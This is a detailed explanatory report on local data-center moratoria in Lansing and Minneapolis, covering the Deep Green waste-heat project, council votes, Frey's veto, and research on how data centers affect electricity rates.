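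If the board had adopted a six-month pause on May 18, the pause would have expired two days after the draft arrived. The board would have needed an extension to hold hearings and vote on the new rules, so the residents who had asked for twelve months were right about how long the work would take. But the majority's approach had not let Microsoft proceed ahead of the new rules. Rejecting the pause mainly allowed Microsoft to keep presenting its case while the committee worked. It also lost the majority much of the opponents' trust and most likely brought on a recall election.

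If the board decides on the ordinance and the rezoning before the recall election, the members who rejected the pause will still have a majority. If it waits and all three challengers win, the challengers could join Burtt and Benedict to outvote the other two members. This new majority could then tighten the ordinance or refuse the rezoning without first adopting a pause.

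## Lansing, Michigan: a pause adopted after the project had gone

Lansing, Michigan's capital, adopted a six-month pause on new data centers on July 13, 2026, by a vote of 7-1. The only data center proposal before the city had ended on April 6, when the British company Deep Green withdrew its plan for a downtown site hours before the council was due to vote on it. The council therefore had no application to delay, unlike Lowell Township's board, which had refused to pause while Microsoft's application was on file.

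### A data center that would heat downtown buildings

Deep Green announced the $120 million project in November 2025 with the Lansing Board of Water & Light (BWL), the city-owned utility. The State News' *Proposed Lansing data center scrapped hours before council meeting* (2026) describes a two-story, 25,000-square-foot building. It would have stood on city parking lots along Kalamazoo Street, between Cedar and Larch streets. The data center would have been Deep Green's largest and its first in the United States.

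At 24 MW, the project was at the top of the IEA's range for a conventional data center and far below the 1,400 MW campus in Saline Township. But its power density would have been nearly a kilowatt per square foot, about ten times that of the data center proposed in Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota.

Deep Green's main selling point was its waste heat. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and most data centers pay to get rid of it. Deep Green planned to capture it and deliver it to a connection point on its own site. Luke Gavin, the company's vice president for North America, described the offer to utilities as "completely free," according to Lansing City Pulse's *Deep Green data center*.

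The BWL would then have used the heat in a new hot water system that was replacing its century-old steam network. The steam network has about 9.7 miles of pipe and nearly 200 customers, according to the Lansing Board of Water & Light's *Steam & Hot Water*. Servers don't get hot enough to make steam, but their heat can warm water. The utility pumps hot water through insulated underground pipes to each customer's building, where a heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's heating loop. The cooler water then returns to the BWL for reheating, according to the utility. Deep Green's heat would have replaced some of the natural gas used for that reheating.

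BWL General Manager Dick Peffley expected the free heat to replace about a quarter of the fuel the utility burned for its heating customers, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Proposed downtown data center focused on sustainability*. The estimated saving was $1.1 million. Peffley also said Deep Green would pay for all the required infrastructure, but in later accounts the BWL would pay for the pipe from the edge of Deep Green's property.

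Giving the heat away would also have cut the electricity that Deep Green needed for cooling. The company projected a power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data center's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, of 1.03 to 1.17. City Pulse gives an average of about 1.8 for data centers generally. At the upper end of Deep Green's range, the comparison works out as follows:

24 MW ÷ 1.17 = 20.5 MW of computing equipment

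20.5 MW × 1.8 = 37 MW for the same equipment in an average data center

Those savings depend on demand for the heat, and downtown buildings need much less of it in July than in January. Doug Bessette, who studies community responses to energy projects at Michigan State University, told City Pulse that if the country was going to keep building data centers, this was how he would recommend doing it. But he called the emphasis on sustainability somewhat misleading, because a data center always needs more energy than it can give back.

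In January 2026 residents learned that the project included a 16 MW fuel cell plant, which Deep Green would build and the BWL would own. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Douglas Jester, a former BWL commissioner, said the plant would emit far less of the pollution that harms people nearby than burning the gas would, but still 60% to 70% as much carbon dioxide. Bessette doubted the fuel cells would arrive on time and thought diesel generators might end up providing backup power.

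Deep Green does not seem to have changed the size of the project. Reports from the announcement to the day of the withdrawal give 24 MW. The 32 MW figure comes from an article written afterward, Lansing City Pulse's *After Data Center Withdrawal in Lansing, Activists Balance Celebration with Vigilance*. The fuel cells were to supply two-thirds of the project's power, according to *Bloom Energy Has a Pattern of Downplaying Toxic Waste*, a post on the anonymous local blog Rhinoceros. The higher figure is almost certainly a mistake, because their 16 MW is two-thirds of 24 MW but only half of 32 MW.

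### The planning commission says no, then yes

Deep Green needed the council to approve both a land sale and a rezoning. The lots were in a downtown district that did not allow industry, so the company asked for industrial zoning with a condition limiting the land to a data center.

The planning commission, which advises the council, put off its decision on November 5 after residents filled the room and the hallway. In December it voted against the rezoning and, minutes later, in favor of selling the land for $1.4 million, according to WKAR's *Lansing planners leave door open for controversial data center*. The two votes made little practical sense together, because Deep Green had no use for land it could not build on. But Jack Pressman, the company's development manager, called the vote on the sale "an excellent signal" to the council.

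The council considered the plan on February 9. Nearly 200 people came and about 90 spoke, most of them against it, according to WKAR's *Proposed Lansing data center draws hundreds to meeting to express disapproval* (2026). Deep Green CEO Mark Lee said the building would not be used for generative AI. Gavin had earlier said that tenants might run specialized AI tools, such as machine learning for drug discovery. Both statements could be true, but the company's later binding promises did not restrict what tenants could run.

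Council member Ryan Kost worried that the city could not hold Deep Green "legally accountable" for what it was offering. Another member, Deyanira Nevarez Martinez, said the company had requested the rezoning too early because the city still owned the land. She also asked Lee whether he had any environmental impact studies of the site, and he said he did not yet, according to Rhinoceros' *Is the Council Being Set Up to Vote on Deep Green Blind?* (2026). The council went into a closed session that night, and the meeting ran past midnight.

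Four days later, Deep Green gave up its planned February 23 vote and started again. It resubmitted the rezoning request jointly with the city and put some of its promises into contracts, as Lansing City Pulse's *Trudging the depths on Deep Green proposal* reports. They included:

- a payment to the city of $1 million a year through the BWL;
- closed-loop cooling that would use about as much water as 15 homes;
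- payment in advance for the energy infrastructure the project required;
- standard published rates for electricity and water;
- compliance with the downtown noise limits.

The 15 permanent jobs were still an estimate. A city spokesperson said Mayor Andy Schor, who supported the project, could have fixed the zoning problem by offering the condition himself, but Deep Green preferred to start over. The new request addressed Kost's complaint about accountability better than it addressed the objections of residents who opposed any data center downtown.

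In early March the planning commission reversed itself and recommended both requests. The council set a hearing on the sale for March 23 and one on the rezoning for April 6, according to WKAR's *When Lansing residents can weigh in on data center, liquor stores* (2026). One resident, Ivan Droste, expected an "inevitable rubber stamp."

### One vote short

Droste was probably wrong, because the sale needed more than a simple majority. Under Lansing's charter, selling city land requires either a public vote or the approval of two-thirds of council members, according to Rhinoceros' *A Conflict Question Could Reshape the Deep Green Land Sale Vote* (2026). On an eight-member council, that means six votes. A rezoning in Michigan ordinarily needs only a majority of the members, five in Lansing, although a formal protest by nearby landowners can raise that to two-thirds.

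The blog cites a mid-March count by the television station WLNS of five likely votes for the sale, two against (Kost and Adam Hussain) and one leaning against. Nevarez Martinez said on April 6 that she too would have voted no. Lansing City Pulse's *No data center in Lansing after Deep Green withdraws plans* reports that "at least three" members were opposed. With three opposed, the rezoning could have passed 5-3, but the sale would have failed by one vote.

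Even the fifth vote was in dispute. Jeremy Garza, one of the likely supporters, was vice president of UA Local 333, a plumbers and pipefitters union whose members hoped to work on the project. Rhinoceros argued that the charter's conflict-of-interest rule barred him from voting. Deep Green withdrew before the council had to address that argument.

Lee emailed the mayor and the council about the withdrawal on the afternoon of April 6. He gave no reason in the email, according to WKAR's *Proposed data center won't move forward in Lansing as Deep Green withdraws* (2026). In a public statement, he said the company's commitment to "building data centers the right way has never been stronger" and that it was still working with communities in the region. Deep Green most likely withdrew because it did not have the six votes. It could in theory have asked for a public vote on the sale, but by the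 blog's count 43 people had spoken against the project at the March 23 hearing and six in favor.

The fuel cells made the project easier on the grid, but they were also why Nevarez Martinez, a council member who accepted the need for data centers, opposed it. She called the proposal "not just a data center" and said that in her professional opinion a power plant did not belong in downtown Lansing.

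Schor then withdrew the sale agreement and the city's own rezoning request, as FOX 47 News' *Deep Green withdraws Lansing data center application* (2026) reports. If Deep Green came back, it would have to start over. The BWL said it would continue building its hot water system but would have to reassess the design and costs. Schor asked people who had suggested housing on the parking lots to send him proposals. Jerry Norris, who runs a community center called The Fledge and had opposed the data center, thought the invitation was insincere.

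### Why draft a pause with no project left?

About two weeks after the withdrawal, Kost put a draft moratorium on the council's agenda. He said residents had opposed "a lot of things" about Deep Green and that their objections gave the city a starting point for its rules, according to FOX 47 News' *Lansing considers data center moratorium after downtown plans pulled amid neighbor pushback*. Activists also wanted a pause. Soph Zuber, a Michigan State student and member of an environmental group, said people were excited by the win but wary of further proposals.

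They had good reason to be wary, because the city had unusual power over Deep Green. The company wanted to build on public land in a district that barred industry, so it needed the council's consent. A developer that bought private land already zoned for industry might need neither a sale of city land nor a rezoning. Nevarez Martinez wanted to close that gap, and on the day of the withdrawal she said she was introducing rules to prohibit data centers in commercial districts and require case-by-case review in industrial ones.

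By June she was describing data centers as a separate use that would "always be conditional." She told FOX 47 News (*Lansing moves toward temporary data center moratorium*) that under her ordinance, a company that bought an industrial parcel would have to apply for a conditional use permit before putting a data center on it. The pause would keep new projects out while the city worked on this change.

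The council was in no hurry, though. The Committee on Development and Planning could have discussed Kost's draft on May 4 but did not send it forward until June 15. On June 22 the council scheduled a public hearing for July 13, and it voted the night of the hearing. The process took about twelve weeks, compared with ten days in Ravenna, where the council was trying to act before a planning commission meeting. Lansing had no such deadline. The delay did no known harm, but if a developer had bought an industrial site in May, the city would have had no pause in place.

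### Was the pause a "closed sign"?

The Lansing Regional Chamber of Commerce, which had supported Deep Green from the start, objected as soon as the committee acted. It compared a moratorium to hanging "a closed sign" on the capital's front door, and said Lansing had a chance to lead with the Deep Green project but "chose not to." The council never voted, the mayor supported the project and the company withdrew on its own, so "chose not to" is not quite accurate. But the Chamber was right that the project lacked enough support.

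Tim Daman, the Chamber's president, was more worried about companies that would look elsewhere without contacting the city. "We may never know the opportunities we'll miss," he told FOX 47 News. He may be right, but such losses would be nearly impossible to measure. The BWL, which had backed Deep Green, stayed neutral and said it followed the city's direction.

At the July 13 hearing, Jason Brown of UA Local 333 said a pause could hurt Lansing's economy and that the city seemed to him "unwilling to hear any new ideas" about growth. Brad Clark, a resident, accepted that the city might need time to write rules, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*. He warned that if the real aim was to exclude data centers, residents would lose investment and tax revenue.

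Kost replied that the pause did not tell businesses to go elsewhere, because many communities around Lansing and across the state had done the same. This is a fair answer to the claim that Lansing had singled itself out, but it doesn't address Daman's concern, since a developer put off by one pause could be put off by all of them. Trini Pehlivanoglu, the council's vice president, came closer to answering Clark when she said the city could not promise to stay free of data centers and would use the six months to define them and draft regulations.

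Nichole Keway Biber, an organizer with the environmental group Clean Water Action, listed the protections she wanted, including money set aside for demolition, an environmental impact statement before construction and a ban on nondisclosure agreements. If such terms drove a data center company away, she said, "then good." She also wanted to prohibit new fossil fuel emissions, which would have ruled out Deep Green's gas-powered fuel cells. In February, she had said she would rather keep the parking lot than have the data center.

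Garza cast the only vote against the pause. He said other businesses also had noise and water problems and asked why the council did not apply its environmental concerns to all development. "Golf courses use more water than data centers," he added, according to 1320 WILS's *Lansing City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*. This was probably true of Deep Green, which had promised to use about as much water as 15 homes, but not of every large data center with evaporative cooling. Garza's broader point has some merit, because a citywide noise limit would cover data centers without the city having to define "data center". But it would not determine where a 24 MW building should go, or whether a gas-fueled power plant could come with it.

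### What the 182 days cover

Ordinance 1359 adds a chapter to the city code that imposes "a temporary moratorium on new Data Centers," according to a notice from the City of Lansing (2026). The notice mentions no size threshold or exemptions. *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (Nelson, 2026) describes the effect more narrowly, as a halt on the council considering new proposals. The difference could matter for a project on industrial land if it needs no council vote, because a pause that bound only the council would not stop it. The notice's wording suggests that the pause is broader.

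The expiry date depends slightly on the source. Michigan Public reports that the pause runs from July 27, 2026, to January 25, 2027, but the city clerk's notice gives July 28 as the effective date. The two can be reconciled if July 28 counts as the first day:

July 28, 2026 + 181 days = January 25, 2027, the 182nd and last day

A developer could then apply on January 26 unless the council had extended the pause or adopted new rules.

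### Seven weeks left in December

By early December the council had apparently neither extended the pause nor adopted permanent rules. Nevarez Martinez's proposal would settle where data centers could go and what kind of permit they would need, but she had not publicly given figures for noise, water or power, which are usually the hardest parts to write. Deep Green had already agreed to limit noise and water use and to pay for infrastructure, and those promises could provide a starting point.

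The schedule makes an extension likely. Kost's draft of the pause took about twelve weeks to get from the agenda to a final vote, even though it only had to stop new projects. A zoning amendment also has to go through the planning commission. At the same pace, the council would have needed a finished draft by early November to avoid a gap, though it could move faster.

The neighboring city of East Lansing has already found six months too short. It adopted a pause on March 17 and gave its planning commission until September 17 to finish a study, according to FOX 47 News' *East Lansing Reviews Data Center Zoning Laws* (2026). The city later extended the pause to March 17, 2027. In October a working group from several city departments presented proposed limits on noise, building size and water use, but a final draft was unlikely to reach the council before December, according to East Lansing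 Info's *New Data Center Regulations Previewed at Community Meeting*. East Lansing had no formal applications either. Lansing started four months later and had shown less work in public, so finishing by spring would be good progress.

No new proposal had surfaced in Lansing by early December, but one had appeared nearby. In late October, Lighthouse Sustainability said it was exploring a data center in Delhi Township, south of the city, where Lansing's pause did not apply. Within days, township officials urged the developers to "cease all efforts," House (2026) reports in *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*. Gary Dorris, the company's CEO, suggested that the outcry might not be representative, and his plans were unclear after the township's meeting, according to Ellis (2026) in *Data center plans unclear after Delhi Township meeting goes against proposal*.

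## Minneapolis: a six-month pause that ended without new rules

Minneapolis was the only one of the six places where a pause had ended by early December 2026. Its council halted most new data centers on May 21 but left downtown largely open to them. Developers were considering several downtown buildings, whereas Lansing had no project left when it adopted its pause. Minneapolis's pause expired on November 21 with no permanent rules to replace it, because Mayor Jacob Frey had vetoed the council's ordinance and the council had failed to override him.

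### From one year to six months

On April 9, three days after Carver's vote, Minneapolis council members Aurin Chowdhury and Jason Chavez gave notice of an interim ordinance. It would have stopped "the establishment, re-establishment, or expansion of data center uses" throughout the city for one year, with no exemptions. The ban on expansion mattered because Minneapolis already had data centers. Adam Duininck, head of the Minneapolis Downtown Council, a business group, estimated that between a dozen and two dozen were operating downtown, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium*.

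On April 23 the council postponed the discussion to May 21 (Moratorium Nation). The delay gave state lawmakers time to act first, according to Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis City Council approves six-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026). A March bill would have paused new data centers statewide and ordered a report on their energy impacts. It did not pass in time to help Minneapolis, so the delay only gave developers four more weeks to apply under the existing zoning code.

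Axios' *Minneapolis council to consider data center pause as downtown interest increases* (2026) reports that nine of the 13 council members were open to drafting data center regulations but could split over a pause. Frey had not taken a clear side. FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center moratorium* reports that his spokeswoman said in May that data centers should be part of the conversation about downtown's future, but that he wanted to understand their benefits and impacts first.

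At the May 21 meeting, Jamal Osman, the council's vice president, proposed a compromise that would cut the pause to six months and exempt all but the largest downtown projects. Chowdhury accepted the change, and the council voted 8-5 for the amended version, according to council member Whiting's *5.21.26 Scorecard* (2026). Majority leader Aisha Chughtai said she supported the compromise to make "meaningful progress," though she thought it shortsighted to see data centers as the answer to downtown vacancies.

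The pause took effect that day because a Minneapolis zoning moratorium applies as soon as the council introduces it, before any committee hearing or final vote and without the mayor's signature. According to Whiting, introductions usually pass unanimously, but this one led to a long debate because of its immediate effect. Ravenna's council had needed an emergency clause for its pause to take effect immediately.

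The pause was already in force when the council confirmed it in June. The council's Business, Housing and Zoning Committee heard more than an hour of public comment on June 16 and voted 5-1 in favor, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis data center pause heads back to City Council*. The full council approved it 7-5 in a final vote on June 25. "This is not a ban on data centers, y'all," Chowdhury told the meeting.

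### What the downtown exemption covered

To qualify for the exemption, a project had to be downtown, in the area enclosed by Interstate 35W, Interstate 94, Plymouth Avenue and the Mississippi River. It also had to have less than 350,000 square feet of new or expanded space.

| Location | Under 350,000 square feet | 350,000 square feet or more |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown | Could go ahead | Paused |
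| Rest of the city | Paused | Paused |

Several accounts wrongly apply the size limit to the whole city. Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) describes the pause as covering data centers larger than 350,000 square feet. The opening of Daily Planet DC's article and the summary table in Whiting's scorecard contain the same mistake, although both sources give the correct terms further down. Under the actual terms, a 55,000-square-foot data center, the size of the one proposed in Inver Grove Heights, could have gone into a downtown office tower during the pause but not into a building on East Lake Street.

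The size limit was so high that it probably excluded nothing anyone wanted to build downtown. It was 35 times Champaign County's threshold, and well above the 250,000 square feet that Bommarito gives for a hyperscale building. At the density of Deep Green's Lansing project, 0.96 kilowatts per square foot, a project at the Minneapolis limit would need:

350,000 square feet × 0.96 kW = 336,000 kW, or 336 MW

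A downtown office tower is very unlikely to get a connection of that size. Duininck described the projects his group supports as 10 to 20 MW. In practice, the pause was a six-month ban outside downtown and had almost no effect within it.

Some members had good reasons to want the pause to cover the rest of the city. During the June debate, a council member who represents the Phillips neighborhood, south of downtown, worried about a strategy to bring more data centers into "already polluted neighborhoods," Audacy reports. A pause with a citywide size limit would have given Phillips little protection, because a small data center could still have opened there.

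### Empty offices and the tax bill

Supporters of the exemption were thinking mainly of property tax. Each year Minneapolis decides how much property tax it needs in total and divides that amount among owners by property value. Downtown values fell for five years in a row through 2025, but the total did not fall with them, so homeowners had to pay a larger share.

The argument for data centers as a remedy relied heavily on one sale. The Sleep Number building, a downtown office building with a data center, sold in early 2026 for $235 million, about eight times its assessed value, while most downtown buildings were selling at deep discounts. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer said the higher value meant $2 million in city taxes rather than $250,000. Whiting, who voted for the pause, also cited the sale and called data centers "a unique opportunity" to reverse the shift of the tax burden onto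 homes.

Shaffer's figures imply an extra $1.75 million a year, assuming the assessor follows the sale price. That would save Minneapolis's other taxpayers an average of about $4 per resident, based on a population of about 430,000. This is a significant amount from one building, but saving each resident $40 would take ten similar sales, and Duininck told Axios he knew of only "a handful of buildings" where data centers were under consideration.

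The Sleep Number building is also unusual because its builders designed it around 1980 to hold a data center. Duininck said a suitable building needs high ceilings, floors that can carry heavy equipment and a location where noise is manageable. Many office towers would not meet these requirements. He said data centers were no "silver bullet" and that his group would not support them in all kinds of vacant space.

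Duininck proposed something more modest. A data center on one or two floors of a large tower, or in the basement of the Dayton's Project, a former department store, could help pay for a new use of the remaining floors. The Sleep Number building still has two stories of corporate offices and a showroom alongside its servers. Duininck thought the realistic alternative for some towers was to stand vacant for 10 or 20 years, and said downtown had spare electric capacity that data centers could use without new infrastructure.

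Council President Elliott Payne told Axios that some predictions of a downtown rescue felt like "wish-casting." The evidence available in May mostly supported his skepticism, since one sale of a specially built property is weak evidence about an ordinary tower. But a member who didn't expect a rescue still had enough reason to support the exemption if they thought two or three buildings might benefit.

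### Did the city need a pause to write rules?

Chowdhury mainly argued that the zoning code was out of date. She told the June hearing that "existing zoning categories were designed for older telecommunications infrastructure" and did not adequately address modern data centers. She wanted the city to have information, policies and protections in place before data centers grew. Payne called the six-month pause "a practical move" while the council worked on permanent regulations, according to MPR News.

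At the same hearing, Marya Hart of the Sierra Club's North Star Chapter listed harms that poorly regulated data centers might cause, from drained aquifers to higher electric bills. Much of her list concerned giant data centers, which would be hard to site in Minneapolis. Supporters of the pause also cited a March Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their local area.

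Duininck called the pause "completely unnecessary" because the council could study regulations without one. After the June vote, he still thought an ordinary ordinance change would have been better, but he praised Chowdhury and Osman for finding some middle ground. His group had taken eight council members through the Sleep Number building over two or three weeks.

The construction unions mostly agreed with him. Jake Pettit of Pipefitters Local 539 told the June hearing that data centers provide thousands of hours of work for the union's members. The Minneapolis Building and Construction Trades Council saw no need for a pause but acknowledged the effort to "minimize unintended harms" by shortening it and exempting smaller downtown projects.

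Shaffer and Michael Rainville, who both voted no, were more concerned about investors. Rainville said developers invest in cities where they have confidence. Shaffer preferred a six-month pause to a year-long one but thought investors would take even the shorter pause as a sign that the city was closed.

The downtown exemption weakened both sides' arguments. Shaffer's warning was weaker because the investors most likely to come to Minneapolis could go ahead anyway. Chowdhury's argument was also weaker, because developers were looking downtown, where they could still apply before the rules were ready. The strongest remaining reason for the pause was to protect neighborhoods outside downtown, where a small data center might be the closest thing to a hyperscale campus that residents would ever face.

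A dispute in the North Loop, a downtown neighborhood, showed this gap in the pause. During the summer, a data center developer planned to buy the Minnesota Star Tribune's former printing plant, which is next to apartment buildings. The plant is inside the exempt area, so the pause would have stopped the project only if it reached 350,000 square feet. The developer backed out after a public backlash, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to require case-by-case approval of new data centers* (2026).

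### The study and the first proposal

On the day it introduced the pause, the council voted 13-0 to order a study of how other cities regulate data centers. Staff were to compare rules in the region and nationwide, focusing on urban areas, and examine the effects on tax revenue, the environment and the power grid. The unanimous vote supports Duininck's point that members who disagreed about a pause could agree on research.

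The City of Minneapolis has published the resulting report and says its rules should define a data center, decide where one can go, limit its size, reduce noise and require operators to report their planned energy and water use. Servers that support only the property they are on would usually not count as a data center. A hospital or an office with its own server room would therefore know whether the rules applied to it, while a company in Carver might not.

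City officials also warned residents that Minnesota's state building code governs building components and systems, and that a city cannot write its own version. Minneapolis can require an operator to report its water use, but it may therefore be unable to dictate what equipment the operator installs. Champaign County's draft, by contrast, sets rules for cooling equipment.

The first zoning proposal appeared in mid-August and was much looser than the later ones. According to *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* (2026), a council member's newsletter, it called for "Primary Zoning" for data centers downtown, under which the council could not legally reject one solely because residents opposed it. Outside downtown, an overlay district (extra rules on top of the ordinary zoning) would let developers seek approval on most major commercial corridors, including East Lake Street and West Broadway.

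The newsletter's author, who wanted no data centers anywhere in the city, complained that the Frey administration had taken the proposal offline within days and replaced it with vaguer language. If that account is right, the complaint about transparency was fair, though it is normal for early drafts to change. By November, the staff's version allowed new data centers only downtown.

The city opened a 60-day comment period in August, and the Planning Commission scheduled a hearing for October 13. By November 10, the city had received about 1,600 written comments. A large majority of the commenters opposed data centers, and nearly half wanted a complete ban, according to an analysis in MPR News' *Data center regulations up for vote at Minneapolis City Council* (2026). People who write to a council are rarely typical of the city's residents, but the comments showed council members how much organized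 opposition they would face.

### Four versions of the rules

By the second week of November, the council had to choose among proposals that differed mainly on size and on who would approve each project.

| Version | Limit on server space | Council vote on each data center |
|---|---|---|
| City staff | 175,000 square feet | No |
| Planning Commission | 50,000 square feet | Yes |
| Council committee, November 9 | 150,000 square feet | No |
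| Full council, November 12 | 150,000 square feet | Yes |

The committee's compromise would also limit new data centers to existing downtown buildings that had other uses. Frey had told the television station WCCO in August that a data center should not be a building's sole use. The compromise would also require any data center with more than 50,000 square feet of server space to buy into a renewable energy program.

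Floor area is as rough a measure of power demand here as in Champaign County, so the size limits may be less strict than they look beside the 350,000 square feet in the pause. At Deep Green's density, a 50,000-square-foot data center would draw about 48 MW and a 150,000-square-foot one about 144 MW, which is above the IEA's figure for a hyperscale site.

All 12 members at the November 9 meeting supported the compromise; Whiting was absent. Attempts to add a full ban or to require a council vote on each data center failed 6-6.

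Three days later the full council added the requirement that it approve each project and passed the ordinance 7-6. Whiting voted yes, so his return probably decided the vote. Shaffer, one of the ordinance's lead writers, voted against the final version. So did Osman, whose amendment had made the pause possible in May. He had consistently opposed requiring council approval because he expected Frey to veto it.

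Chowdhury considered case-by-case approval the next best thing to a ban. She said it would allow "an up or down vote that evolves with the industry" and let members consider what a data center was for, such as AI surveillance technology. Fixed rules can go out of date when the industry changes, as it has with the rapid rise in server density. But zoning normally deals with a building's effects on its surroundings, such as noise and traffic, so a council that refused a quiet data center because of its tenant's software would find that decision harder to defend.

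Shaffer repeated the tax argument, saying that when downtown property values collapse, the tax bill "moves onto homeowners and renters." She said a handful of small data centers in empty buildings would help move it back. She conceded that they bring few permanent jobs, but said they bring more than vacant space does. Soren Stevenson, who voted yes, had already responded to that argument in committee. "We don't need more computers in our downtown," he said. "We need people down here."

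### Frey's veto

Frey vetoed the ordinance over the council's power to approve each data center. He wrote in his veto letter that this power would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and "result in a de facto ban," according to MPR News' *Data center regulations will go before Minneapolis City Council again next month* (2026). He offered to sign the staff's original proposal, which he called "one of the strictest data center regulatory frameworks in the country."

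Case-by-case approval is common in zoning and need not be arbitrary. Champaign County's draft also requires it for large data centers, but applicants could learn roughly what they had to show from the draft's many pages of written standards. Frey's objection is strongest if the council could refuse a project that met every standard in the ordinance, and Chowdhury's "up or down vote" suggests she wanted the council to have that power.

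The vote count makes the claim of a de facto ban less convincing. A data center would have needed seven votes. The six members who opposed the ordinance were mostly open to downtown projects, so a developer might have needed to persuade only one more member. Whiting was an obvious candidate, since he had praised the Sleep Number sale in May and opposed a blanket moratorium.

Still, a developer would have had to pay for a design, and perhaps for an option on a building, before knowing how the 13 council members would vote, and some would have gone elsewhere. Frey was probably right that the rule would discourage many applications, including good ones, but it would not have been a ban.

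Overriding the veto required nine votes, two more than the ordinance had received. The council had arranged to meet again on November 20 in case of a veto, and the override attempt failed that day. The pause expired on Saturday, November 21, with no new rules (McBride, 2026, *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*).

The schedule had left almost no time to respond to a veto. The council passed its ordinance nine days before the pause was due to end, and any replacement had to go back to the Planning Commission for a hearing. The one-year pause that Chowdhury and Chavez first proposed would have lasted until spring 2027, leaving time for a second attempt. Champaign County's board had restored its pause to twelve months to avoid this kind of problem. In Minneapolis, a longer pause might not have passed. Six months would have been enough if the council had voted in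 October or left out the provision that Osman warned about.

### The replacement ordinance

On November 20, the day the override failed, the council sent a new data center ordinance to the Planning Commission. The commission will hold its hearing on December 14, and the council expects to vote on December 17. CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step* calls this fast-tracking the new rules.

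CBS News summarizes a new deal that would allow data centers only downtown, cap their size, and require no council vote on individual projects. The vetoed ordinance also kept new data centers downtown and capped their size, so the main change is apparently the removal of the council vote. Under the new version, a developer whose project met the written standards could expect approval, and residents who opposed a particular building would have to show that it broke a rule.

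The new version should have a good chance of passing. It removes the provision Frey cited as his reason for the veto, and all 12 members present on November 9 backed a compromise without that provision. Some of them may have done so only to move the ordinance forward, and those who want a ban could vote no in December. But the six members who rejected the November ordinance would need only one more vote to pass it.

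The Planning Commission recommended both the 50,000-square-foot limit and a council vote on each data center the first time, and it may do so again on December 14. Its advice does not bind the council, which had already set the limit three times as high in November. Restoring the council vote would risk a second veto.

### What a developer could apply for in the gap

From November 22 until a new ordinance takes effect, Minneapolis has neither a pause nor rules written for data centers. A developer can apply under the existing zoning code, with its older telecommunications categories, in any district where the code allows the building. None of the November conditions apply, so the developer faces no limit on server space and does not have to use an existing building, share it with other tenants, or buy renewable energy.

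The end of the pause changed little downtown, where a project under 350,000 square feet could already go ahead. The main change is in the rest of the city. A company could now propose a small data center in a commercial or industrial building in Phillips or along East Lake Street. The pause had prevented such proposals, and the replacement ordinance is expected to prohibit them.

State law still restricts large projects. Minnesota requires an environmental review of projects that could have significant environmental effects, and the developer must complete it before any government can issue a final permit. Priscilla Villa-Watt of the state's Environmental Quality Board told Daily Planet DC that the requirement also covers expansions that need permits or approvals. An old building that needs major electrical work to hold AI servers might therefore need a review too. The board cannot enforce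 the requirement, so enforcement is up to the agency that issues the permit, which for a building permit would be the city.

A small project below the state's thresholds could move faster, but it would have less than four weeks before the December 17 vote. Filing by then might not be enough to keep the project under the old rules, because the developer would first need a vested right. The project would also face the kind of opposition that drove the buyer away from the North Loop printing plant. No developer had publicly announced an application outside downtown by early December, so the gap had apparently not yet harmed the city. The risk will grow if the council misses its December date or Frey vetoes the second ordinance as well.

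## What the evidence says about the claims on both sides

People in the six places made many of the same claims about electric bills, water, noise, jobs and taxes. Economists have studied the effect on bills most closely, and some estimates show data centers raising bills while others show them lowering bills. The largest water figure in Champaign County's debate almost certainly counts the same water many times over. There is little evidence on noise or on whether a pause drives investors away or wins a town better terms.

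### How a data center can raise or lower other people's bills

Electricity rates cover the cost of fuel, which rises with every unit sold, and the fixed cost of power plants, transmission lines and local wires. A new data center makes grid operators run more expensive power plants, which pushes rates up. It also spreads the utility's fixed costs over more sales, which pushes rates down.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, show that the average price falls if new demand costs less to serve than the system's current average cost. The cost of serving it includes any new power plants needed to keep the supply reliable. Suppose a utility sells 2 million megawatt-hours a year at an average cost of $150 each, and a 24 MW data center adds 210,000 megawatt-hours. If the new demand costs $80 per megawatt-hour to serve, the average falls. If it costs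 $200, the average rises:

($300 million + 210,000 × $80) ÷ 2.21 million = $143

($300 million + 210,000 × $200) ÷ 2.21 million = $155

How data centers affect electricity prices depends heavily on how much spare capacity the local grid has. E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices* contrasts North Dakota, where prices dropped as large users absorbed cheap wind power, with PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. PJM's grid was already congested when the data centers arrived.

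### What happened to household bills

Watten and his coauthors compared states from 2015 to 2024. A simple comparison could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore predicted data center growth from the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, long before companies were choosing sites for data centers. By this method, 10% more data center capacity lowered household electricity rates by about 0.4%. They estimate that growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rate by about 6%.

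The highway method is clever but relies on a fragile assumption that the old highway plan affects today's electricity rates only through data centers. Highways also attracted factories and warehouses, and the study's controls for each state's population and economic output may not fully account for them. Two of the study's three authors work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which profit from selling more power. The authors caution that future supply constraints could reverse the effect.

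MIT researchers used utility data from 2010 to 2024 to estimate that the arrival of data centers raised household electricity rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Across all customer types, the increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, smaller at publicly owned ones and absent at cooperatives. It was also larger in states that had deregulated power generation.

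Another working paper, from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, covers 385 data centers and 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. It estimates that new data centers added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices, about 4% of the total increase over the period, and $5.40 to industrial prices (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*).

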